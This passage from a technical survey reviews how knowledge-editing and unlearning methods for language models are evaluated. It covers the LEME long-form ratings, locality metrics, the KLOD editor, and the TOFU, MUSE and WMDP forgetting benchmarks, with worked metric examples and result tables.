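| CrispEdit, successive batches | 71.1 | 72.8 | 66.5 | 39.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 74.9 | 50.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5 | 25.2 | 61.1 | 10.9 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CrispEdit scores 80.5% after three times as many edits, far above any result in the earlier run of 1,000 edits. The comparison favours CrispEdit because this version trains on all the edits together, but the version that receives them in successive batches still reaches about 70% on zsRE. Without the prompt, AlphaEdit does better than either version on CounterFact, so the ranking can depend on how the tester phrases the question, even under a realistic protocol.

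Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, report both kinds of score. Their editor, GLIME, makes one edit after another. Alongside the usual loss on the target string, it trains the model to prefer the better of two responses to unrelated prompts, which should help it keep writing well. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found the following reliability scores, using string matching for the generated answers:

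| Editor | MQuAKE, teacher forcing | MQuAKE, free generation | zsRE, teacher forcing | zsRE, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIME | 0.937 | 0.830 | 0.915 | 0.670 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.912 | 0.604 | 0.882 | 0.538 |
| WISE | 0.479 | 0.193 | 0.379 | 0.073 |
| GRACE | 0.310 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.021 |

GLIME leads AlphaEdit on MQuAKE by only 0.025 under teacher forcing but by 0.226 in free generation, so testing only with teacher forcing would have missed most of the difference. Teacher forcing doesn't always give the higher score, though. On reworded MQuAKE questions, AlphaEdit scored 0.497 under teacher forcing and 0.514 in free generation. One possible reason is that teacher forcing checks for the target at fixed positions, while a string match can find it later in a sentence.

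A graded score can separate some failures that a right-or-wrong verdict groups together. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) has a judge rate generated answers from 0 to 5 and tells it to choose the lower score when in doubt. In its examples for two-step questions, an answer that gets the first step right and then digresses receives a 3, while an answer that starts with the edited fact but then retracts it and returns to the old fact receives a 0. Digression is therefore penalized less than contradiction, a distinction the judge for QAEdit did not make.

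Results from different papers aren't necessarily comparable even when both use free generation. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to the same Llama model, LocFT-BF scored 99.8% with bare prompts in the test by Jeong and colleagues. In the test by Ikram and colleagues, it scored 10.9% with bare prompts and 61.1% with the question-answering prompt. The two tests score answers differently and may also have used different editor settings, and neither paper includes a comparison that would explain the gap.

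## Does an edit hold through a long text, and what else does it change?

Most of the tests described so far check only a short answer. A user may ask for an article in which the edited fact is one of dozens of statements. The article can state the new fact and contradict it two sentences later, or it can change facts not mentioned in the edit request. To count changes to other facts, a tester has to decide which facts should have stayed the same, and the edit request often doesn't specify them.

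### LEME: articles about an edited subject

*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024) introduced LEME, which tests edits in paragraph-length texts. Earlier work on ROME scored longer texts automatically, but without checking the scores against human judgement.

Each test case has two prompts, and the model responds to each independently. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one prompt asks for an article about the tower that covers its city, country, location and architect. The other asks for an article about the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands, including its city, nearby landmarks and restaurants. The prompts name these properties but don't give their values. Rosati and colleagues chose the related subject from Wikidata by counting its links to the edited subject and the old answer.

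Raters then answer nine questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions cover five qualities:

- edit consistency: the article on the tower treats the new fact as true, and the article on the park doesn't contradict it;
- factual consistency: most of the other known facts are still true;
- internal consistency: the articles contradict neither themselves nor each other;
- topicality: each article stays on its subject;
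- naturalness: the text reads as if a person had written it.

The human survey was small. It covered 12 edits from CounterFact, each with articles by the unedited Llama-2-7b-chat, by the same model after a ROME edit, and by the researchers. Eight computer science students gave 648 ratings. Their agreement was only 0.348 on Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance, even after Rosati and colleagues had replaced surveys with very low agreement or poor quality.

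For the main experiments, they trained a separate small model for each question on 7,164 ratings by GPT-4, and added the human ratings. To check these automatic raters, they trained a version on half of the human ratings and compared it with the other half:

| Quality | Agreement among people | Agreement of automatic rater with people |
|---|---|---|
| Edit consistency | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Factual consistency | 0.21 | 0.45 |
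| Naturalness | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Topicality | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Consistency between the articles | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Consistency within an article | −0.02 | 0.12 |

The scores for edit consistency are therefore fairly trustworthy, and those for factual consistency less so. People agreed with each other about contradictions no more than chance would predict, so their judgments couldn't reliably be used to check the automatic rater.

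People agreed much more on a narrower task. Four of the researchers read an article and a single claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889", and marked whether the article supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. Their agreement was 0.63 in a trial and 0.65 in the main round. A classifier trained on these labels was right on 85% of held-out claims.

### What the articles showed

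The main experiments used 300 edits, of which 100 came from CounterFact and 200 from zsRE, half of them false and half true. These are the average ratings for Llama-2-7b-chat:

| Editor | Edit, in article on the subject | Other facts, in article on the subject | Other facts, in related article | Consistency between articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| In-context editing | 4.7 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
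| Fine-tuning | 5.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| MEMIT | 5.4 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

ROME and MEMIT made the new fact most visible, but they also did the most damage to other facts about the same subject, which Rosati and colleagues call factual drift. The separate claim classifier also labeled more of the known facts as contradicted after ROME and MEMIT edits than before. Their paper contrasts these two editors with MEND and in-context editing, but fine-tuning caused almost as much drift on this model.

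MEND's good score for other facts partly reflects weak edits, since an edit that changes nothing cannot cause drift. On CounterFact, it raised edit consistency only from 1.2 to 1.6. On the true zsRE statements, MEND appears to balance the edit and other facts better than ROME, scoring 5.0 and 3.1 against ROME's 5.4 and 2.4, but the model already knew 58% of those statements before the edit. The overall no-edit score of 2.2 for edit consistency is probably too low, because the paper lists identical no-edit scores for the true and the false zsRE statements, which is implausible.

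The unedited model scored 3.5 for other facts, which means it often got them wrong or left them out. It may also have known little about many of the subjects. Only 18% of the CounterFact edits replaced a fact it had known, and the rest taught it something new.

Short tests are a poor guide to how an edit affects a long text. Rosati and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the ratings and the usual short scores for the same edits. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the edits in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The highest value was 0.17, between edit consistency and locality. Edit consistency and short-form edit success correlated at only 0.10, although both are meant to measure whether the edit worked. Factual consistency had almost no relationship with any short score. Noise in the ratings would lower these correlations, but it is unlikely to explain such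 small values for edit consistency, which raters agreed on most.

In one example of drift, an edit changed the actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland, and the related article then described her teacher, Denis d'Inès, as Polish too. Other articles contradicted themselves. One credited the iPod to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple. In another case, an edit gave the writer Paul Guimard a Russian birthplace, and the model wrote about a Russian cosplayer of the same name born in the 1980s. The related article still described the original Guimard, so the model had in effect invented a second person instead of changing the first. Rosati and colleagues found these cases among the lowest-rated articles, so the cases illustrate types of error but not their frequency.

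Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, also report results for long-form editing, though they mainly study which layer of a model to edit. At each layer, they take the product of the loss gradients for the old and the new answer, and they choose the layer where this product, averaged over a sample of edits, is largest. They then edit that layer with R-ROME, a corrected version of ROME.

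On 135 passages from UnKEBench, this choice of layer raised Llama-2-7B's ROUGE-1 score, which measures overlap in single words, to 0.65, from 0.53 with the layer chosen by the original ROME paper's method. The model reproduced the passages more closely but did worse on reworded questions, where ROUGE-L fell from 0.38 to 0.32. With Gemma 3 12B, the new choice scored lower on both measures.

None of these scores would detect the Polish teacher or the second Paul Guimard. Datta and colleagues also count a set of biographies as long-form, but they scored the edit there by the share of matching tokens under teacher forcing, and checked generated text only for repetitiveness. This newer work covers more recent models than LEME but doesn't repeat LEME's checks for drift and contradiction.

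### When has unrelated text changed?

An edit can change a text generator's output without making it worse. When asked who painted the Mona Lisa, an edited model might answer "It was Leonardo da Vinci" instead of "Leonardo da Vinci", which is just as useful to the user.

The usual locality score is the share of positions at which the original and edited models have the same most probable next token under teacher forcing. Both *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* and the KLOD paper define locality this way. Any change in the most probable token lowers the score, even if the new token is equally good or corrects an error in the original model.

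The score can count a tiny change as damage and miss a large one. Suppose a model gives two good opening words probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, and an edit swaps the two values. The position counts as damaged because the top token changes, although the KL divergence is only 0.0002. At another position, an edit lowers the top token from 0.95 to 0.55 and raises a wrong one from 0.05 to 0.45. This position counts as unchanged because the top token is the same, but the KL divergence is 0.41, and a user who samples from the model will get the wrong word almost half the time.

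| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | all next-token probabilities before and after the edit | whether a shift makes the text worse |
| Identical tokens | the top token at each position | equally good alternatives, and large shifts below the top |
| Perplexity | the probability of the actual next word in existing texts | any change among the other words |
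| Task accuracy | answers on general benchmarks | damage to facts outside the benchmarks |
| Factual consistency, as in LEME | listed facts against a generated article | facts that nobody listed |

The share of identical tokens on unrelated prompts and the average benchmark score can give sharply conflicting results for the same model. Jeong and colleagues measured both after making 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, using five benchmarks that cover school mathematics, academic knowledge, open questions, sentiment and translation. One of the editors, UltraEdit, calculates its weight changes in a single step without training.

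| Editor | Identical tokens, CounterFact | Task accuracy, CounterFact | Identical tokens, zsRE | Task accuracy, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 62.1 | 100% | 62.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 15.8% | 25.5 | 36.1% | 35.3 |
| UltraEdit | 6.4% | 60.8 | 35.2% | 60.6 |
| LocFT-BF | 1.9% | 41.9 | 51.2% | 62.1 |
| KLOD | 44.8% | 60.8 | 86.5% | 61.4 |

The zsRE edits with LocFT-BF changed nearly half of the predictions on unrelated questions but did not change task accuracy. UltraEdit changed more than nine in ten predictions on CounterFact, and task accuracy fell by little more than one point. Either many of the new predictions were as good as the old ones, or the benchmarks don't cover what the model lost. The second explanation is plausible for CounterFact, whose locality prompts ask about subjects similar to the edited one. Choosing between these explanations would require checking whether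 the changed answers are still right.

Ranking the editors by KL divergence gives yet another order. On the answers to CounterFact's locality prompts, the divergence was 4.5 for UltraEdit and 4.8 for AlphaEdit, although their task accuracies were 35 points apart. LocFT-BF had the highest divergence of these editors, 10.1, but kept much more of its task accuracy than AlphaEdit.

Jeong and colleagues did not extend their free-generation test to locality because, they explain, an exact match with the correct answer would measure something different from agreement with the original model. An LLM judge could compare the meaning of the original and edited models' answers, but it would need a rule for cases where the answers differ and both are acceptable, such as two good biographies of the same person.

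### KLOD: keeping the other probabilities in proportion

KLOD, the editor that Jeong and colleagues propose, is a form of fine-tuning designed to protect locality. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a higher probability for the target and ignores how the remaining probability is divided. In this invented example, two edits raise "Burnham" to the same level as the next word:

| Next word | Before | Edit A | Edit B |
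|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Starmer | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Sunak | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| the | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The usual loss is the same for both edits. Edit A keeps the other words in their original proportions of 60 to 18 to 12, whereas Edit B reverses their order. Jeong and colleagues argue that such shifts accumulate over thousands of edits to the same weights and damage unrelated outputs. KLOD therefore minimises

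L = L_odds + 0.6 × L_nt + 1.2 × L_prefix

L_odds raises the probability p of each target token, but only up to a threshold, normally 0.85. For one token, it is

max(0, log(0.85/0.15) − log(p/(1 − p)))

This is 1.73 at p = 0.5 and zero once p reaches 0.85, so the loss stops rewarding further increases.

L_nt preserves the non-target distribution. At each target position, KLOD removes the target token, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and calculates the KL divergence between the original and edited models. The result is 0 for Edit A and 1.51 for Edit B. L_prefix is the ordinary KL divergence at the earlier positions, which contain the question. MEND's locality loss instead compares the two models on unrelated texts.

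L_nt made the largest difference on CounterFact. Removing it lowered the share of identical tokens from 44.8% to 9.2%, while task accuracy stayed at 60.8. When only L_prefix was removed, the share was still 41.3%. On zsRE, the two terms mattered about equally, and removing both lowered the share from 86.5% to 50.9%. KLOD kept its advantage over long sequences of edits. After 150,000 zsRE edits, about 60% of tokens were identical, twice the share with LocFT-BF.

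This protection made the edit less likely to carry over to other wordings of the question. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to almost 1 increased generality on CounterFact from 47.4% to 62.4%, but the edit also affected more of the unrelated prompts, and the share of identical tokens fell to 19.5%.

When an answer has many correct wordings, the proportions that KLOD preserves aren't always worth keeping. Edit A leaves "Starmer" at 0.10, so sampling will still produce the outdated name about one time in ten. Edit B moves that probability to "the", which might begin "the Labour politician Andy Burnham". Edit B could therefore be better on the edited question itself, though L_nt penalises it. The tests of KLOD used the most probable tokens, so they don't show how often the old answer appears in sampled text.

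### The target in the wrong place

Edited models also tend to produce the target where it doesn't belong. In one LEME example, a ROME edit made the model treat the composer Benedetto Marcello as a jazz musician. The model then gave his parents the surname Jazz and called him "Benedetto Jazz". After another edit, a model used "Boston" as a word for many different things, including a profession.

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) measures this tendency with EVOKE, a benchmark with four tasks in which the edit target is the wrong answer. On these tasks, nearly all successfully edited models gave the target a higher probability than the unedited models did. The effect was very strong for every editor when distracting text preceded the question. Editors such as ROME, which locate a fact in the model and then change it, were especially prone to tie the target to the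 subject alone. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may become more likely to continue "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" with "Rome".

MEND and FT-L, a restricted form of fine-tuning, seemed to overfit less. But they also did much worse on paraphrases of the edited question, and *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* concludes that their edits had largely failed.

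The appearance of edit targets on unrelated prompts accounts for only part of the damage to locality. Jeong and colleagues counted how often the top token on an unrelated prompt changed to a token from the edit's target. With only L_odds, 98.0% of CounterFact predictions changed, and 19.0% switched to the target. With all of KLOD's terms, 55.3% changed and 12.0% switched to the target. On zsRE, 13.5% changed, but only 0.05% switched to the target. One likely reason is that zsRE's locality questions have little to do with the edited fact. The count of switches may also be too low for both datasets, because they compared each prompt only with its own edit, so a switch to one of the other 2,999 targets was counted as some other change.

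### Which other statements should change?

Some drift follows correctly from the edit. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, an article should also place it in Italy. Rosati and colleagues accept that some edits should change other facts, but their rating guide treats such changes inconsistently. Raters are supposed to ignore the new fact when they judge factual consistency, yet the guide has them mark down an article for putting the tower in Rome, because an old fact places it in France. Some of the drift measured for ROME may therefore be a correct result of the edit.

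The Champ de Mars is a harder case because the guide's criteria for edit consistency and factual consistency conflict. An article that puts the park in Rome near the tower gets full marks for the first but the lowest mark for the second. An article can avoid the conflict by leaving the park in Paris and not mentioning the tower, even though the prompt asks for nearby landmarks.

The request states only that the tower is in Rome, and several histories would make this true:

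- Gustave Eiffel built the tower in Rome, and the Champ de Mars in Paris never had one;
- he built it in Paris, and somebody later moved it;
- the park and the tower have both always been in Rome.

Each history leads to a different article about the park, and each article could be free of contradictions. Preferring the smallest change doesn't tell us which history to choose, because which change is smallest depends on which facts we count. The first history leaves the park where it is but changes where the tower was built and what stands in the park. The third keeps the tower and the park together but moves the park out of Paris, which breaks its connection to every street around it. Philosophers study such choices as belief revision, and Hase and colleagues raised the problem for language models in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024).

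People also invent details to fill the gaps an edit leaves. LEME's instructions for human writers include a sample article for an edit that changes the jazz musician Olu Dara's genre to opera. In the sample, one of his albums becomes a jazz opera in which he sings the leading tenor role. Neither detail is in the edit request, but both help the new fact fit with what the reader already knows about him.

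Ripple-effect tests check consequences that are easier to agree on. Rosati and colleagues describe the RippleEdits benchmark by Cohen and colleagues (2023) as a good step toward checking these consequences in short answers. WikiRecent, a dataset from the same work, contains questions about the edited subject under another name and about facts that follow from the edit by reasoning or by logic. For example, if an edit makes Ben Anna's brother, Anna must be Ben's sibling.

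Editing methods often fail to produce even these consequences. Datta and colleagues used R-ROME to edit three models, trying every layer of each. At the best layer for each score, the edited models got 98% to 99% of the target tokens right on WikiRecent's edited prompts. On the questions about consequences, GPT-2 XL got 33% right, Llama-2-7B 58% and Gemma 3 12B 61%. The paper gives no scores for the unedited models on these questions, so some of the correct tokens may not be due to the edit.

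Ripple tests need a fixed answer to each question, so they leave out the cases that the edit request doesn't decide. Jeanne Moreau's new birthplace makes it false that she was born in Paris, but it doesn't determine her first language, when she came to France or her citizenship, so either answer about her citizenship could be right. Nothing about the new birthplace implies that her teacher was Polish, so a tester can count that claim as drift with some confidence.

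When an edit is a true update, questions that the request leaves open still have correct answers. For example, a request that states only that Andy Burnham is prime minister doesn't give enough information to work out who his chancellor is. Leaving the old chancellor in place may be wrong, so the user has to add the new name to the request or accept an outdated article. When the edit is an invented fact, such questions have no correct answer unless the user writes one, as in the detailed world descriptions used for synthetic document finetuning.

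The articles about the tower and the park shouldn't contradict themselves or each other, whichever history the model writes. LEME's raters agreed no better than chance when judging this kind of consistency. Agreement was much better on the claim checks, so comparing the two articles one statement at a time might be a more reliable test.

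## How is forgetting checked in generated text?

Very different texts can count as successful forgetting, as long as they don't give the old information. TOFU, the benchmark about fictitious authors, contains the sentence "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." The table lists five invented answers from models that should have forgotten it. The score is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the sentence's words that the answer repeats in the same order.

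| Answer | ROUGE-L recall | Reveals the genre? |
|---|---|---|
| Running running running running | 0 | no |
| I don't know. | 0 | no |
| She writes romance. | 0.1 | no |
| Mostly historical fiction. | 0.2 | yes |
| Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Romance. | 0.8 | no |

The fourth answer reveals the secret but scores only 0.2, while the last names the wrong genre and scores 0.8 because it copies the rest of the sentence. No cut-off separates the leak from the other answers, and nonsense gets the same score as a polite refusal. Researchers have therefore added comparisons with a retrained reference model, checks of meaning and separate ratings of the writing.

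### TOFU: comparison with a model that never learned the facts

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) teaches models the facts through fine-tuning, which takes little enough compute to repeat without the forget set, producing a reference model. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. In a first attempt, it gave most authors a birth year between 1970 and 1980 and often put words such as "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. A model might guess such facts without having learned them, so the researchers then set each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and other details in advance.

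The unlearning methods start from Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, both fine-tuned on all 200 authors. The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors. For each size, the reference is a copy of the base model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors.

Llama's answers had a ROUGE-L recall of 0.36 before fine-tuning and 0.98 after it. The first score was probably that high because the correct answers repeat many words from the questions. A model without the facts therefore doesn't score zero, and an unlearned model that does has probably lost more than the facts.

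The truth ratio measures whether a model still prefers the right answer. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in similar wording. An answer a with |a| tokens gets the score

s(a) = P(a | question)^(1/|a|)

which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities under teacher forcing. The truth ratio is then

R = (average of s over the five wrong answers) / s(paraphrased right answer)

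Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the original wording. Suppose the right genre has a score of 0.60 and the wrong ones have 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. The wrong answers average 0.30, so R is 0.5. Other invented models might give these results:

| Model | s, right answer | Average s, wrong answers | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the genre | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
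| Never learned it | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Avoids the right answer | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Produces only nonsense | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

The ratio is almost the same for the last model as for the one that never learned the genre, because it doesn't depend on how probable the answers are overall. Dividing by length also makes large differences in probability look small. If all six answers have ten tokens and the right one is a hundred times as probable as each wrong one, R is 100^(−1/10), or 0.63.

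To get a single figure for forgetting, Maini and colleagues calculate R for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two distributions:

D = max over r of |F_unlearned(r) − F_reference(r)|

where F(r) is the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most r. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means that the test found no difference, while a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of one. When the researchers compared Llama before unlearning with the reference for 20 forgotten authors, the p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹.

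A p-value also depends on the number of questions. By the usual approximation, a gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4 for 2 authors (40 questions), 0.0007 for 10 authors (200 questions) and 0.0000002 for 20 authors (400 questions). Forget quality therefore can't be compared across forget sets of different sizes, and a high value on the smallest set is weak evidence that the two models are alike.

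TOFU measures the model's remaining abilities with a second score, model utility. This is the harmonic mean of the probability of the right answer, ROUGE and the truth ratio, each measured on questions about retained authors, real authors and world facts. One very low score therefore lowers utility sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have a harmonic mean of 0.31, compared with an ordinary average of 0.81. Utility doesn't include the forget set, so a model that writes nonsense only about forgotten authors can still keep a perfect score.

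Maini and colleagues tested four simple methods, including gradient ascent and training on "I don't know" answers. When the models had to forget 2 authors, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05, even after ten rounds of training. With more authors to forget, some models reached high forget quality but became unusable. One unlearned model, when asked about an author's future plans, began a sentence and then repeated the word "running".

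Newer methods got better results. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, also from 2024, reports a forget quality of 0.99 for forgetting 2 authors. For 10 and 20 authors, the paper uses the reference model's ROUGE score as the target, rather than zero. Its method came closest, while the other methods scored much lower because most of their answers were nonsensical.

### What MUSE added

TOFU's facts are short and invented. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, again with a reference model fine-tuned only on the retain set. They measured:

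- verbatim memory: the model continues the opening of a forgotten text, and ROUGE-L compares the result with the real continuation;
- knowledge: the model answers questions about the text, again scored by ROUGE;
- privacy: whether an outsider could tell that the text was in the training data;
- utility: the model answers questions about the retain set.

They also repeated the utility test with larger forget sets and with several unlearning requests in a row.

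The privacy score relies on the fact that a model usually has a lower loss on texts it was trained on. In effect, its AUC is the chance that a random forgotten text looks less familiar to the model than a random text it never saw. The reference model's AUC on the news articles was 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected if nothing distinguishes the two groups. The score is

privacy leakage = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_reference) / AUC_reference

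An AUC of 0.70 would give +49%, and an AUC of 0 would give −100%. A strongly positive score also indicates a leak, because a text that looks abnormally unfamiliar is evidence that somebody tried to remove it.

These are some of the results for the news articles:

| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
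| Reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0% | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2% | 0.0 |
| NPO + training on retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 105.8% | 40.5 |

Gradient ascent has perfect scores for memory and knowledge, and its privacy score is just outside the 5% that Lee and colleagues allow. But its utility is zero, which means the model can no longer answer questions about the retain set either. By contrast, after NPO with additional training on the retain set, the model hardly recites the articles any more but still answers many questions about them, so a test of verbatim memory alone would have missed most of what it remembers.

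TOFU in particular is still in wide use. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes it as the "de facto testbed" for language models. But both benchmarks begin by fine-tuning a model on the texts it will later have to forget. In a newer study, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, found that this step already makes the model much worse at following instructions, which makes any later loss of general ability harder to interpret. (The year is that of the conference, in February 2027.)

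Fan and colleagues instead use WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that models acquire during ordinary training. This avoids the initial damage, but WMDP lacks the low-compute reference model that makes TOFU and MUSE useful.

### Multiple-choice and open questions

WMDP normally tests forgetting with multiple-choice questions, so a model that guesses among the four options gets about 25% right. Fan and colleagues unlearned biological knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with twelve methods and tested the resulting models with multiple-choice and open questions. For the open questions, they calculated the share of answers that an entailment model classified as implying the correct one. The prompt included two examples of the answer format, so that a badly formatted answer would be less likely to be counted as forgetting.

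They then repeated the scoring with a larger entailment model and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table shows seven of the twelve methods. ELM steers the model towards the answers of a copy prompted to act as a novice. DPO makes refusals more probable than the old answers. IDK+AP trains on refusals while protecting normal answers to retained questions. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that doesn't compare the model with the original.

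| Method | Smaller entailment model | Larger entailment model | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| ELM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| DPO | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| RMU | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| IDK+AP | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| GradDiff (gradient difference) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SimNPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Apart from ties, the three judges put all twelve methods in the same order. GPT-4o-mini was usually stricter, by up to 0.10. The matching order is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one judge, although judges with similar averages may still disagree about individual answers.

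Results on the two question formats agreed less well. NPO and RMU were almost equal on multiple choice, with 28% and 27% correct, but 16% of RMU's open answers still implied the correct answer, compared with 2% of NPO's. Methods that train refusals did worst on multiple choice, while their results on open questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.38. One likely reason is that multiple choice has no option for refusing, so a model trained to refuse still has to pick a letter.

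NPO's low score on open questions may come from nonsense answers rather than better removal of knowledge. In one example, both unlearned models chose the same wrong option. When asked the question without answer options, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string, and the RMU model wrote an ungrammatical sentence unrelated to the question. All three judges count nonsense as forgetting because it doesn't imply the correct answer.

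The internal scores for the answer letters point to the same problem. NPO pushed the scores for A, B, C and D down to similarly low values, below those of the tokens in the nonsense output. RMU kept the scores closer to the original model's and mainly changed their order.

The disagreement was even greater for retained ability. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison of NPO and RMU on Qwen2.5-14B:

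| Test | Format | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge (lower is better) | multiple choice | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Hazardous knowledge (lower is better) | open | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | multiple choice | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MathQA, mathematics | multiple choice | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | open | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| IFEval, following instructions | open | 0.14 | 0.45 |

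When the models had to write their own answers to GSM8K problems, the NPO model solved none and the RMU model solved 90%. Yet on the multiple-choice tests, NPO seems to harm the model only slightly more than RMU does. The mismatch between the two kinds of test may vary in size between models. On Llama, NPO's MMLU score was 14 points below RMU's, so multiple choice did reveal some of the damage there.

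### Rating the writing separately

If an evaluation also rates the quality of the text, it can distinguish a model that has forgotten a fact from one that can no longer write. *ReLearn*, described earlier for its vague replacement answers, scores forgetting and text quality separately.

One forgetting rate counts an answer as forgotten if it contains less than 30% of the key names and terms in the reference, or if an entailment model finds that it contradicts the reference. Nonsense counts as forgotten under the first condition because it contains few of those terms. The second condition can be too generous, because an answer that discloses a person's email address but gets their city wrong might count as forgotten.

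GPT-4o then rates each answer's fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. There is also an automatic Linguistic Score, which combines perplexity with two measures of vocabulary variety from research on the speech of people with Alzheimer's disease. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat on questions about forgotten TOFU authors:

| Model | Forgetting rate | Perplexity | Linguistic Score | Fluency | Relevance |
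|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.03 | 17.0 | 0.11 | 4.88 | 4.32 |
| Gradient ascent + training on retain set | 1.00 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| NPO + KL penalty on retain set | 0.68 | over 10⁹ | 0.000000002 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| ReLearn | 0.81 | 29.4 | 0.08 | 4.76 | 3.55 |

Gradient ascent has the best forgetting rate, but its fluency and relevance ratings are close to the minimum. ReLearn's answers are almost as fluent as the original model's.

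Perplexity can't replace these ratings. It was lower for the gradient ascent model than for the original one, because a word repeated many times is easy to predict. The NPO model's average perplexity was over a billion, although GPT-4o rated its answers fairly fluent. A few extreme answers may have dominated that average. The Linguistic Score has the same problem because it includes perplexity, and it ranks the NPO model far below the gradient ascent model.

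Three volunteers also rated answers without knowing which model had written them. Gradient ascent scored 4.94 for forgetting, 1.02 for fluency and 1.04 for relevance, while ReLearn scored 4.30, 4.90 and 4.72. The difference hardly showed on general benchmarks, which contain no questions about the forgotten material. The gradient ascent model scored 44.2% on MMLU, compared with 45.2% before unlearning.

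Yoon and colleagues, who extended TOFU to reasoning models, use token entropy, which measures how varied an answer's tokens are. A text that repeats one token has an entropy of zero, so the measure catches the "running" example. It would miss other kinds of broken text, such as a string of unrelated words, which would get a high score.

### Forgotten content in written reasoning

Scoring a long chain of reasoning as a single text can hide how much the model has retained. Suppose the original reasoning has three steps of ten words each, and no two steps share a word. An unlearned model outputs the same three steps in reverse order. The longest common subsequence is then only one step long, so ROUGE-L recall is 10/30, or 0.33, even though the output contains all three steps.

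R-TOFU, a benchmark by Yoon and colleagues, instead compares each original step with the most similar step in the new text and averages the results. In this example, every step has an exact match, so the score is 1. Yoon and colleagues report that this method detects remembered content that whole-text scores often miss.

Whole-text scores can also overstate how much information remains. Yoon and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two texts can stay high when the model repeats sentences or phrases, even if the essential reasoning is gone. Step-by-step matching can also overstate it, because a general remark such as "I need to recall this author's awards" can match an original step without revealing an award. In addition to the step scores, GPT-4o therefore reads the question, the correct answer and the new reasoning, and rates from 0 to 1 how much of the forgotten information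 remains.

### Testing the scores themselves

Because so many scores are available, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested them on models whose knowledge they had controlled. They trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2 1B on information about 20 TOFU authors, some in question form and others as biographies or paraphrases. They trained another 30 on similar material without that information. A good score should be higher for models in the first group. This is again measured with an AUC, the probability that a random model from the first group scores higher than a random one from the second.

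They then took about 400 unlearned models and checked whether low scores persisted after quantization and after retraining. Quantization stores the weights less precisely, in this case with 4 bits each. It adds no information, so a low score should stay low. For the retraining test, they trained each model on the forget set again and compared how fast its score rose with how fast the reference model's score rose. They divided the reference model's gain by the unlearned model's gain, so gains of 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. A faster gain than the reference model's suggests that the unlearned model still had some of the knowledge.

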